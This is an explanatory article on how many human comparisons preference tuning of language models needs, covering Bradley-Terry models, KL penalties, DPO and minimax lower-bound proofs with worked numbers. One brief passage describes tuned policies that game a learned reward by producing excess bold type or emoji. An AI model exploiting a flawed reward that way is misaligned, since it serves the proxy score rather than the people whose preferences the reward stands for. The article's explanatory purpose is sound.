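# How many human comparisons it takes to align a policy: minimax bounds, with and without privacy

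## From human comparisons to a tuned policy

Preference tuning is a stage in training large language models. People read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and developers then adjust the model to write more responses like the ones people chose. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, chat-based RLHF data made up the vast majority of the company's alignment training at the time of its Claude 4 models. The company has since added other material, such as documents about the character it wants the model to have.

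Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. But each comparison takes an annotator's time and yields at most one bit of information. Researchers therefore study how many comparisons a method needs before the tuned model comes close to the best one available.

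In the theory, the model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The theory leaves out the network that computes those probabilities. Most of the theory also treats each prompt as a separate problem that ends after one response, a simplification called a contextual bandit.

### One record

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check a recent source, since political positions change. The user prefers GPT-4's answer. In the theory, the record contains only the prompt x, the two responses a₁ and a₂, and a label y for the winner, without the user's reasons or any measure of how much better the winner was.

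The standard setup starts with a reference policy, π_ref, which is the model before preference tuning. It has usually already learned to follow instructions by imitating good answers. In each round, a prompt is drawn from a fixed distribution, π_ref generates two responses independently, and a person picks one. After n independent rounds, the learner fits a reward function, which scores every response to every prompt, and then chooses a new policy whose responses score well.

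The PRISM record departs from this model because two different systems wrote the answers. Such departures are common, since developers often reuse public datasets. When the model that wrote the responses is unavailable, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, recommend first training a stand-in reference policy on the responses that people preferred. Whoever wrote the responses, the data are informative only about the kinds of response they contain. Coverage is how often the data contain the responses that a good policy would choose, and it appears in most of the bounds.

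Privacy matters because a record can expose a person. The label reveals an opinion, and the prompt may reveal far more. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer who asks about changing medication for early-onset Parkinson's disease. Companies do keep such text. Anthropic, for example, stores the entire related conversation for up to five years when a user clicks thumbs up or down, and may train on it. Attackers can sometimes extract training examples from a trained model.

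### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn a reward from choices, the learner needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Nearly all of the theory uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(a₁ beats a₂ | x) = σ(r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If the first response has a reward of 3 and the second a reward of 2, the difference is 1 and the first wins with probability σ(1) = 0.731, so people pick the worse response more than a quarter of the time. At a difference of 0 the two responses are equally likely to win, and at a difference of 3 the better one wins about 95% of the time. The same model extends to rankings of K responses, where a person picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. A pairwise comparison is the case K = 2.

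Only differences in reward affect the labels. Rewards of 103 and 102 predict the same choices as 3 and 2, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The shift can even vary from prompt to prompt, since adding any function f(x) to the reward leaves every win probability unchanged. This doesn't affect which policy is best, because a shift that depends only on the prompt adds the same amount to the value of every policy. Rafailov and colleagues point out that two rewards that differ by such a shift also have the same optimal policy when tuning includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy. Theorists therefore fix the shift by convention.

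It is riskier to assume that everyone shares one reward function. Annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring these differences can produce a policy that suits the intended population poorly. One extension multiplies the reward difference by each person's reliability, so for someone with reliability 0.5, a difference of 1 gives a win probability of only 0.62. The basic sample-size bounds leave out these differences between annotators and give the number of comparisons needed to learn a single shared reward.

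### How many rewards are possible

The number of comparisons also depends on how many reward functions the learner has to tell apart. The most studied case is the linear model, which Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use throughout:

r(x, a) = θ · φ(x, a).

Here φ(x, a) is a fixed, known list of d numbers that describes the prompt and response together, and θ is an unknown list of d weights. In a language model, φ is typically the network with its last layer removed. The dimension d is 768 for the small version of GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. The reward difference is θ · (φ(x, a₁) − φ(x, a₂)), so fitting the reward is a logistic regression on differences of features. The learner picks the maximum-likelihood estimate, the θ that makes the observed choices most probable.

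In practice, developers usually train the whole reward network, so the features φ change along with the weights. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they hold φ fixed to simplify the analysis.

The main alternative to the linear model assumes only that the true reward is one of N candidates, which can take any form. If a wrong candidate's predictions differ noticeably from those of the true reward, the probability that it still looks best after n comparisons shrinks exponentially in n. Ruling out all such candidates therefore takes a number of comparisons proportional to log N, which is 13.8 for a million candidates and only 27.6 for a trillion.

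Infinite classes reduce to the finite case by approximation. The learner replaces the class with a finite set of functions such that every member of the class is close to one of them. The size of the smallest such set is the covering number. For the linear model, a grid with 100 values for each of the d weights has 100^d points, and the logarithm of that number is about 4.6d. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) can therefore state a result for finite classes and obtain the linear case by replacing the logarithm of the class size with d, up to logarithmic factors.

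### Two goals

The simplest goal for the new policy is a high expected reward:

J(π) = E[r(x, a)], with x from the prompt distribution and a from π.

The best policy under J always answers each prompt with its highest-reward response. The suboptimality gap of a learned policy is the best policy's J minus the learned policy's J. Some theorems replace the best policy with a specified comparison policy, typically one that the data cover well.

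Developers rarely maximise a fitted reward without restraint, because the fit is trustworthy only near the responses that people actually compared. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, mention policies that produce too much bold type or too many emoji because the learned reward happens to favour them. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which gives the KL-regularised objective:

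V_η(π) = E[r(x, a)] − (1/η) E[KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) over the responses that π generates. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π gives more probability to responses that the reference policy seldom generates. A small η means a strong penalty, and as η grows the objective approaches J. Many papers write β for 1/η. The gap is again the highest possible V_η minus the V_η of the learned policy.

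The best policy for V_η has an explicit formula, known as the Gibbs form:

π_η(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) exp(η r(x, a)) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimal policy is the reference policy with its probabilities shifted towards higher reward.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a good one with reward 1 and a poor one with reward 0, and the reference policy writes the good one 10% of the time.

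| Goal | How often the best policy writes the good response | Gap of the untuned reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| V_η with η = 1 | 23% | 0.06 |
| V_η with η = 5 | 94% | 0.45 |
| J (no penalty) | 100% | 0.90 |

Under the strong penalty, a completely untuned policy has a gap of only 0.06, and even the optimal policy for η = 1 writes the poor response 77% of the time. A bound on one kind of gap therefore cannot be compared directly with a bound on the other. Weng and colleagues note that one can often be converted to the other under certain conditions.

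### Fitting the reward first, or the policy directly

RLHF in the narrow sense first fits a reward to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, then searches for the policy that maximises V_η under the fitted reward. The Gibbs formula gives this policy, but its normaliser Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so developers approximate the optimum with a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does not fit a separate reward. It solves the Gibbs formula for the reward, r(x, a) = (1/η) log(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) + (1/η) log Z(x), and substitutes this into the Bradley-Terry model. The Z(x) term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the two responses' rewards. The probability of each observed choice then depends only on the policy and the reference policy,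 and DPO adjusts the policy to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

With unlimited data, and with model classes rich enough to contain both the true reward and the optimal policy, RLHF and DPO reach the same value. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that RLHF does at least as well as DPO if only the policy class is too small, and that the order reverses if only the reward class is too small. Reward models are sometimes smaller than the policy. InstructGPT, for example, paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion.

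DPO and reward learning can also need different amounts of data when both classes are adequate. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which only k of the d reward weights matter. DPO's estimation error on this task is at least of order d/n, while a reward learner that looks for sparse solutions achieves about k log(d)/n. With d = 4,096 and k = 10, the numerators are 4,096 and roughly 83, ignoring constants. The task was built to bring out this difference, so it does not show that DPO needs more data than reward learning on typical tasks.

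### From a gap to a number of comparisons

Theorems in this field usually bound the gap after n comparisons. Setting the bound equal to a target gap g and solving for n gives the sample complexity, the number of comparisons that brings the gap below g.

For plain expected reward with a linear model, Zhu and colleagues give a method whose gap is of order √(d/n) when coverage is adequate. Setting C√(d/n) = g, where C collects the constants, gives n = C²d/g², so halving the target gap takes four times as many comparisons. The guarantee holds with high probability over the draw of the data. Requiring greater certainty raises n slowly, because the bound depends only on the logarithm of the permitted chance of failure. A chance of one in a thousand adds about 7 to d.

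Under the KL-regularised objective, the gap can fall faster, in proportion to η/n. Setting Cηd/n equal to the target gap g gives n = Cηd/g, so halving the target only doubles the number of comparisons needed. Zhao and colleagues proved a sample complexity of order 1/g for preference data when g is small, whereas earlier analyses of the same objective had given 1/g². Their learner collects data in two rounds and uses a partly tuned policy in the second.

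The difference is large at the dimensions of real models. With d = 4,096 and both C and η set to 1, reaching g = 0.1 takes about 410,000 comparisons at the 1/g² rate and 41,000 at the 1/g rate. Reaching g = 0.01 takes about 41 million and 410,000, respectively. Setting C and η to 1 is unrealistic, but it shows the scaling.

The faster rate applies only once the sample is large enough. In *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler problem in which the learner sees noisy rewards instead of comparisons. Leaving out factors for coverage and for the number of prompts and responses, they found a gap of order 1/√n until n is large relative to η², and of order η/n after that. A weak penalty means a large η, so the learner may not have enough data to reach the faster rate.

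Each of these calculations uses an upper bound for one method to find a number of comparisons that is enough for that method. Whether a better method would need fewer depends on the minimax risk, the smallest worst-case loss that any method can guarantee.

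## What minimax optimal means and how a lower bound is proved

Write M for a method, which turns n comparisons into a policy, and P for a problem, which fixes the prompt distribution, the reference policy and the true reward. The minimax risk is

R_n = inf_M sup_P E_P[loss(M, P)].

In the formula, the sup is a method's largest expected loss over all problems, and the inf is the smallest of these largest losses over all methods. Sup and inf mean maximum and minimum, but they also cover cases where no single problem or method attains the extreme value exactly.

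Any method gives an upper bound on R_n, since the best method's worst case cannot exceed that method's worst case. A lower bound is harder to prove because it must hold for every method, including methods nobody has invented. Theorists rarely find R_n exactly. If they show that it lies between c/√n and C/√n for positive constants c and C, its rate is 1/√n, and a method that attains the upper bound is minimax optimal up to constants.

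### Choices that come before optimality

Whether a method is optimal depends on the class of problems it is judged on. If the class contained a single reward function, a method could ignore the data, always return the best policy for that reward and have zero loss. Lafferty, Liu and Wasserman (2010), in *Minimax Theory*, describe results that seem to conflict about the difficulty of classification, the task of predicting a yes-or-no label. One line of work found it as hard as estimating the probability of a yes at every point, and another found it easier. Both results hold because they rest on different assumptions about the problems.

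The choice of loss matters as much. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) studies the linear Bradley-Terry model under two losses. When the loss is roughly the average squared error in the reward differences of the compared pairs, no method can do better than order d/n. When the loss is the squared error in the weights themselves, and the feature vectors have bounded length, the limit is of order d²/n. The second limit is larger because the bounded length is spread over d directions, so one comparison reveals little about a typical weight. With d = 4,096, the two limits differ by a factor of 4,096.

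A lower bound also assumes a rule for collecting the data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound for all estimators that learn from pairs sampled from the reference policy, and this bound contains a coverage term. If a different language model wrote the responses, the bound uses that model's coverage instead.

Finally, theorists have to state which quantities they treat as constants. Cho and Sun keep η, the inverse strength of the KL penalty, in their upper bound but treat it as fixed in their lower bound. The bounds match in n, d and the privacy budget, up to logarithmic factors and within a certain regime, but they don't settle whether another method would perform better when the penalty is weak.

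### Two responses and one unknown

The smallest useful example has one prompt and two responses, A and B. Each of n people independently compares them and prefers the better one with probability 1/2 + D, where D = 0.05. The learner knows D but not which response is better. The question is how many comparisons any method needs to reduce its probability of choosing the wrong response to 10%, averaged over the case where A is better and the case where B is better. *Information tools for analyzing tests* (Garivier, 2023) works through the general form of this problem.

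Let P_A be the distribution of the n labels when A is better, and P_B their distribution when B is better. Every method amounts to a set S of label sequences after which it picks A. It errs with probability 1 − P_A(S) in the first case and P_B(S) in the second, so its average error is ½[1 − (P_A(S) − P_B(S))]. The largest value that P_A(S) − P_B(S) can take over all sets S is the total variation distance between the two distributions, written TV. Therefore

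average error ≥ ½(1 − TV).

This is Le Cam's inequality, which *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) derives as a special case of a broader result. The worse of the two error probabilities is at least their average, so a lower bound on the average also applies to the worst case. An average error of 10% requires a total variation distance of at least 0.8.

The total variation distance is awkward to compute for many labels. For one label it is 2D = 0.1, and n labels can have at most n times that distance, but this only shows that the learner needs at least 8 labels. The KL divergence is more convenient because it adds up exactly over independent labels. For one label it is

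KL = 2D ln((1 + 2D)/(1 − 2D)) = 0.1 × ln(1.1/0.9) ≈ 0.0201,

so for n labels it is 0.0201n.

The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality converts this back into a bound on TV. *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) gives a proof. Let p and q be the probabilities of a label sequence under the two hypotheses. Over all sequences, the smaller of p and q sums to 1 − TV and the larger sums to 1 + TV. The product of these sums is at least (Σ√(pq))² by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and this square is at least e^(−KL) by Jensen's inequality. Hence 1 − TV² ≥ e^(−KL), which implies the slightly weaker but simpler bound TV ≤ 1 − ½e^(−KL).

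Putting the simpler bound into Le Cam's inequality gives

average error ≥ ¼ e^(−0.0201n).

The right-hand side falls to 0.1 only when the exponential falls to 0.4, so any method needs at least 46 labels.

Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), is better known and gives a stronger lower bound at this error level, 64 labels. But √(KL/2) reaches 1, the largest possible TV, at 100 labels, so Pinsker's inequality cannot show that the learner needs more than 100, however small the permitted error. The simpler Bretagnolle-Huber bound gives 161 labels for an error of 1% and 620 for an error of one in a million. Canonne recommends the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality because it stays informative when the KL divergence is large.

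For the upper bound, the learner picks the response that wins the majority of votes. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of a wrong majority is at most e^(−2nD²) = e^(−0.005n), which falls below 10% at 461 labels.

### Why 46 and 461 count as a match

Neither number is exact. The best possible rule picks the hypothesis that makes the observed labels more probable, which here is the majority vote. A direct calculation shows that this rule needs about 163 labels. Most of the tenfold difference between the bounds comes from the lower one. Garivier shows that it is about four times too low when the permitted error is very small, while the Hoeffding count becomes accurate. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from the constants inside the logarithms and approaches 1 as the permitted error shrinks.

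The ratio between the two bounds stays about the same as the problem gets harder. With D = 0.005 the bounds are 4,582 and 46,052 labels, each about a hundred times larger than before. Both grow as 1/D², so no method could need only on the order of 1/D labels, and majority voting needs at most about ten times as many labels as the best method as D shrinks. The bounds grow as 1/D² because the better response's expected lead grows as 2Dn while the random variation in the lead grows as √n, so the lead stands out once n is of order 1/D². Someone paying annotators would still care whether the earlier example needs 46 labels or 461, which can't be determined from the rate alone.

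The constant depends on when the learner may stop collecting labels. Garivier shows that if the learner can stop as soon as the labels are decisive, the average number of labels falls to about a quarter of the fixed-sample number when the permitted error is small. Adding noise to the labels for privacy increases the number needed, because it lowers the KL divergence per label.

### From a count to a rate

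The example so far fixes D and finds n. To bound the suboptimality gap, theorists fix n and look for the D that makes the learner's expected gap largest. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win probability of 1/2 + D corresponds to a reward difference of about 4D, so a policy that always writes the worse response has a gap of about 0.20 when D = 0.05. When D is large, the learner seldom picks the wrong response, and when D is tiny, picking the wrong one barely lowers the reward, so the expected gap is largest at values in between. *Geometry, Computation, and Optimality in Stochastic Optimization* (2019) gives the general method, which is to choose the largest separation that keeps the testing error above a positive constant.

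Choosing D = 1/√(8n) makes the KL divergence about 8D² = 1/n per label, so the total over n labels is about 1 for any n. The average error probability is therefore at least ¼e^(−1) ≈ 0.092. Each error produces a gap of about 4D = 1.41/√n, so the expected gap is at least about 0.13/√n on at least one of the two problems. A policy that mixes the two responses does no better, because the same argument covers randomised choices.

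With 10,000 labels, this D means the better response wins 50.35% of the time. For the upper bound, Hoeffding's inequality limits the majority vote's expected gap to about 4D e^(−2nD²), which reaches its maximum of about 1.2/√n at D = 1/(2√n). The minimax gap for two responses is therefore of order 1/√n when rewards are bounded and n is large. For a fixed D, the majority vote's gap falls exponentially with n. The minimax rate is slower only because the hardest D shrinks as n grows.

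The same steps, known as Le Cam's two-point method, work for any two problems that produce similar data but have different correct answers. If those answers are a distance s apart, an estimate closer than s/2 to the truth would reveal which problem generated the data, so accurate estimation is at least as hard as telling the two problems apart. In the version that Lafferty and colleagues prove, the minimax risk is at least (s/8)e^(−n·KL).

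Cho and Sun choose two problems that differ only on one rare prompt. In the two-response example, if only 1% of the records concern the informative prompt, the KL divergence per record falls by a factor of 100 and the minimum number of records rises from 46 to about 4,600. Poor coverage raises lower bounds in the same way, because most of the records don't help distinguish the two problems.

### Assouad's method: many independent signs

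Comparing two problems that differ in a single unknown cannot produce a lower bound that grows with the dimension d. Patrice Assouad obtained such a bound in 1983, a decade after Le Cam's work, by combining many two-way decisions.

Suppose there are d equally common prompts, each with its own pair of responses, and an independent sign for each prompt determines which response is better. The 2^d combinations of signs are the corners of a hypercube, and a linear reward with one weight per prompt can represent any of them. A policy's gap is the reward difference between the two responses times the fraction of signs it gets wrong.

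Labels on one prompt give no information about the sign of another, so the learner has only about n/d useful labels for each sign. The two-response argument then applies to each sign with n/d in place of n. Setting D = √(d/(8n)) makes the total KL divergence for each sign about 1, and the expected gap is at least about 0.13√(d/n) on some corner of the hypercube. The method of Zhu and colleagues has a gap of order √(d/n) under adequate coverage, so no method can improve on this dependence on n and d.

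The construction requires n to be large enough that D stays below 1/2. Other hypercube proofs need more data. For example, *Learning What to Recommend* (2026), which counts wrong signs in the same way for yes-or-no feedback, proves its bound only when the number of rounds is at least a multiple of (d − 1)². At d = 4,096, (d − 1)² is about 16.8 million.

Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, apply the idea to choosing which language model should answer each prompt. They take m prompts on which the policy class can make every combination of two-way choices, and at each prompt they make one of the two models better by √(m/n). Switching which model is better at one prompt changes the distribution of the whole dataset by a KL divergence of at most 1/2, so every method picks the worse model on a constant fraction of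 the m prompts and has a gap of order √(m/n). The bound holds even for learners that use past results to decide which two models to compare next. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) extends the three classical techniques to such learners and recovers them all from one framework.

### Fano's method: many separated candidates

Assouad's method needs a loss that splits into a sum over the signs. Chowdhury and colleagues use it for the error in the weights, where the squared distance between two corners is proportional to the number of signs that differ. The error in reward differences depends on how the features overlap. They found it hard to construct a suitable hypercube for this error, so they used Fano's method instead.

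Fano's method takes N problems whose correct answers all lie at least some distance apart, and treats learning as identifying one of them. If the KL divergence between any two problems is at most k per comparison, then Fano's inequality gives

average probability of a wrong identification ≥ 1 − (nk + ln 2)/ln N.

Identifying one problem out of N takes about ln N units of information, and n comparisons supply at most nk units. ln N also determines how many comparisons are enough to rule out N candidate rewards.

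The full hypercube is a poor choice of candidates because some of its corners differ in only one sign and are too close together. The Varshamov-Gilbert lemma shows that one can discard most corners and keep exponentially many that are far apart. In the version that Lafferty and colleagues prove, at least 2^(d/8) corners remain, and any two of them differ in at least d/8 signs. For d = 4,096, this leaves at least 2^512 candidates, any two of which differ in at least 512 signs, and ln N is at least about 355.

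Chowdhury and colleagues then show that the KL divergence between two Bradley-Terry labels is at most the square of the difference between the reward gaps that produced them. If the candidates' predictions differ by a typical amount t on the compared pairs, n comparisons provide at most about nt² of information. Setting t² to a small multiple of d/n keeps this below ln N, which is proportional to d. The learner then picks the wrong candidate with at least a constant probability, so the expected squared error is at least of order t², or d/n. The factor d comes from the number of candidates here, whereas in Assouad's method it comes from d separate decisions sharing the same n labels.

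### Worst cases, constants and wrong models

A minimax rate describes the hardest problem in the class, which may be very different from a developer's data. If the better response wins 60% of the time, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 116 labels on a pair are enough to identify it with at most a 10% chance of error. The hardest pairs, with win rates close to 50%, would need far more. As *Two New Families of Local Asymptotically Minimax Lower Bounds in Parameter Estimation* (2024) notes, the minimax risk is at least as large as the best achievable average loss under any prior distribution over problems. The gap between the minimax risk and this average loss can be large when hard problems are rare.

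The hard cases can also be artificial. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* describes earlier proofs that use a reference policy unlikely to write the better of two responses even once. Any learner that starts from such a policy needs an enormous number of samples, but developers usually start with a model that already writes some good responses.

The constants in upper and lower bounds can differ by much more than the factor of ten in the two-response example. Roy and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of the same order, up to logarithms. With two models and preference probabilities between 10% and 90%, the constant in their lower bound is about 0.0003. The leading constant in their upper bound is 108.8, which multiplies a slightly different measure of the policy class's complexity, and the bound has further terms. The two bounds therefore establish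 the rate, up to logarithms, but are of little use for choosing a sample size.

All these calculations also assume that the true reward belongs to the class. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that see numerical rewards, where the true reward may include a part that depends only on the prompt and that the class cannot represent. Its error bound for fitting the rewards directly has a term for this mismatch that more data does not remove. Fitting the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt removes the term, because the part that depends only on the prompt cancels.

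Collecting more comparisons does not correct a Bradley-Terry model when preferences form a cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. Roy and colleagues point out that no set of Bradley-Terry scores can represent such preferences, and they aim for the best-fitting scores instead. If all three pairs are equally common, these scores are equal by symmetry, so the fitted model predicts 50% for every pair however many labels the learner collects. Every policy then has a gap of zero under the fitted scores, although people choose A over B 60% of the time.

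## Learning the reward from pairs and from longer rankings

For a linear reward, maximum likelihood reaches the d/n limit on the average squared error in predicted reward differences, but the constant in its guarantee can be in the thousands.

### Why maximum likelihood reaches d/n

Write z for the feature difference φ(x, a₁) − φ(x, a₂), and let y be 1 if the person chose a₁ and 0 otherwise. The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ minimises the average negative log-likelihood

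ℓ(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log σ(θ·zᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(θ·zᵢ))].

The error of θ̂ on the compared pairs is

‖θ̂ − θ‖²_D = (1/n) Σᵢ ((θ̂ − θ)·zᵢ)²,

where θ now stands for the true weights. This is the squared norm set by the data covariance Σ_D = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ, a d × d matrix that records how much the feature differences vary in each direction. An error in the weights counts only as far as it changes a predicted reward difference in the data.

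The size of the error depends on how noisy the labels are and how sharply ℓ curves around its minimum. At the true weights, the gradient of ℓ is an average of the terms (σ(θ·zᵢ) − yᵢ)zᵢ. Each term has mean zero, because σ(θ·zᵢ) is the probability that yᵢ = 1, and the variance of a yes-or-no label is at most 1/4. If each direction is rescaled to have unit variance in the data, it contributes at most 1/(4n) to the gradient's expected squared length, so the total is at most d/(4n). The curvature of ℓ is at least γ in every rescaled direction, where γ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid at any reward difference that can occur. A gradient of length G can therefore shift the minimum by at most 2G/γ, which gives

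expected ‖θ̂ − θ‖²_D ≤ (2/γ)² × d/(4n) = d/(γ²n).

Zhu and colleagues prove a version that holds with high probability, with a small extra term for data that leave some directions unobserved.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, had already proved matching upper and lower bounds of order d/n on the error when each of d items has its own score. They also showed that the error depends on n and d in the same way for numerical ratings as for choices, so which is better depends on how noisy each kind of answer is.

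### Error in the weights themselves

The Euclidean norm measures the error in the weights without regard to the data. Along each of the d principal directions of Σ_D, the eigenvalue λ is the average squared length of the feature differences. The squared error in the weights along that direction is roughly 1/(λn), because comparing responses that hardly differ in a direction gives little information about the weights there. The covariance norm multiplies this error by λ, so each direction contributes about 1/n and the total is about d/n. The Euclidean norm does not, so the total is about the sum of 1/λ over all directions, divided by n.

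If no feature vector is longer than L, no feature difference is longer than 2L, and the d eigenvalues add up to at most 4L². The sum of their reciprocals is then at least d²/(4L²), a minimum reached when they are all equal. With L fixed, this gives the d²/n lower bound on the Euclidean error, which is d times the lower bound in the covariance norm. Part of this difference comes from scale. Chowdhury and colleagues note that if the feature differences follow a standard Gaussian distribution, their typical length grows as √d, and the Euclidean lower bound falls to d/n.

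The Euclidean error can be much worse than d²/n if people compare the wrong pairs. Shah and colleagues represent the items as points in a graph, with a line between any two that people compare. The graph must be connected, since otherwise there is no way to tell from the data how the scores in one part relate to those in another. In the covariance norm, every connected graph gives the same d/n rate. In the Euclidean norm, comparing all pairs equally often gives d²/n, and so does comparing every item with one common item. Comparing each item only with its neighbours in a chain gives at least d³/n.

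Shah and colleagues proved that the sum of reciprocal eigenvalues determines the error when people report noisy numerical differences, and conjectured the same for choices. Lee and Courtade later confirmed one direction of the conjecture by proving sharper lower bounds in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*. For 100 items, the sum is about 4,900 if people compare all pairs equally often, 9,700 if they compare each of the other items with one common item, and 165,000 for the chain. By this formula, the chain needs about 34 times as many comparisons as the full set of pairs to reach the same error, because the estimated difference between its ends adds up the errors of 99 estimates.

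In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) extend the idea to any reward class with a measure they call connectivity. For a linear reward, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. They trained linear rewards on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested each reward on pairs from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. The reward trained on SHP ordered 78% of the test pairs correctly, against 74% for HH-RLHF and 75% for PKU-SafeRLHF. SHP had the smallest learned reward differences of the four, but its connectivity to the test data was about 5 times that of HH-RLHF and 18 times that of PKU-SafeRLHF. Other factors also affect accuracy, since UltraFeedback's own training data did best, at 82%, with lower connectivity than SHP. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF also concentrate on safety, so the comparison cannot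 separate the effect of connectivity from that of subject matter.

### The curvature constant

The slope of the sigmoid at a reward difference t is

σ′(t) = σ(t)(1 − σ(t)) = 1/(2 + e^t + e^(−t)).

It is 1/4 at t = 0 and shrinks roughly as e^(−|t|). If feature vectors have length at most L and the weight vector has length at most B, every reward lies between −LB and LB, so no reward difference exceeds 2LB. The smallest possible slope is therefore

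γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)).

Chowdhury and colleagues use this constant. Zhu and colleagues write LB instead of 2LB in their lemma for pairs, but 2LB in their theorem for rankings split into pairs. The factor of 2 is needed because two feature vectors of length L can differ by 2L.

The error bound has a factor of 1/γ, so the sample size it guarantees is sufficient has a factor of 1/γ². The value of 1/γ² is 16 when all rewards are nearly equal, about 91 when LB = 1, and about 3,200 when LB = 2. With d = 4,096 and a target error of 0.1 in a typical reward difference, 37 million comparisons are enough under the bound when LB = 1, and 1.3 billion when LB = 2.

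### Is the exponential factor real?

Part of the factor comes from the proof above, which combined the flattest slope, found at lopsided pairs, with the largest label noise, found at evenly matched pairs. No pair has both, because the variance of a label equals the slope σ′(t). Standard large-sample theory accounts for this and gives an error of at most about d/(γn), with one factor of 1/γ instead of two. For LB = 2, this lowers the multiplier from 3,200 to 57, although n may have to be very large before the theory applies.

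The remaining factor can be real when the dataset is fixed. Suppose two good responses have rewards close to 2, and people compared each of them only with a terrible response whose reward is −2. Each label favours the good response with probability 98%, so the labels give little information about which good response is better. After n labels, split equally, the variance of the estimated difference between the good responses is about 226/n. It would be 4/n if people had compared the good responses directly, so the indirect comparisons need about 57 times as many labels for the same variance. A factor of 4 comes from using a third response, and a further factor of about 14 comes from the lopsided choices.

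Without a limit B on the size of rewards, no finite number of comparisons can guarantee an accurate estimate of them. Shah and colleagues prove that the minimax error in the estimated rewards grows without bound as B does. If one response's reward is 10 higher than another's, a hundred people will almost certainly all choose the better response, and they would do the same if the difference were 20.

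Choosing a good response rarely requires knowing whether it is better than another by 10 or by 20. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, use this to argue that the exponential factor in earlier bounds on policy loss comes from loose analysis. In their setting, the learner chooses which responses people see. Their proof separates out the rounds in which the learner is still very uncertain and shows that these add only a lower-order term. In the remaining rounds, the reward differences that affect the loss are small, and the sigmoid is steep at small differences.

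Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, obtain a similar result for reward classes that need not be linear. Their method shows the response that currently looks best next to a challenger that might plausibly be better. Once both responses are nearly optimal, their rewards must be close to each other, and the choice between them is informative. For linear rewards, the total loss of both responses over n rounds is at most of order

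d√(LB·n) + (d·LB/γ)²,

up to logarithms. The first term has no exponential factor and dominates for large n. The second still contains 1/γ², though it grows only logarithmically with n.

However, n may have to be very large before the first term exceeds the second. With d = 4,096 and LB = 2, this takes about 10^15 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. These are upper bounds, so the method may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that the exponential factor is negligible at realistic sample sizes. It also doesn't apply to a fixed dataset, where the learner can't replace lopsided pairs with closer ones.

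### Rankings of several responses

Annotators often see more than two responses at a time. For InstructGPT, they ranked several responses to each prompt. The extension of the Bradley-Terry model to rankings, in which a person repeatedly picks the best remaining response, is called the Plackett-Luce model. If a₁ is ranked first, a₂ second and so on, the probability of the ranking is

P(a₁, …, a_K) = ∏ⱼ exp(r(x, aⱼ)) / [exp(r(x, aⱼ)) + … + exp(r(x, a_K))].

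Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0. People rank A first with probability 0.67 and then B above C with probability 0.73, so they produce the correct ranking 49% of the time.

A ranking of K responses gives an order for each of K(K − 1)/2 pairs, but these orders are not independent. If a person ranks A above B and B above C, then A above C follows and adds no information. Three responses therefore have only six possible rankings, fewer than the eight possible outcomes of three independent comparisons. A ranking of four responses carries at most 4.6 bits, compared with 6 bits for six independent comparisons and 2 bits for the top choice alone.

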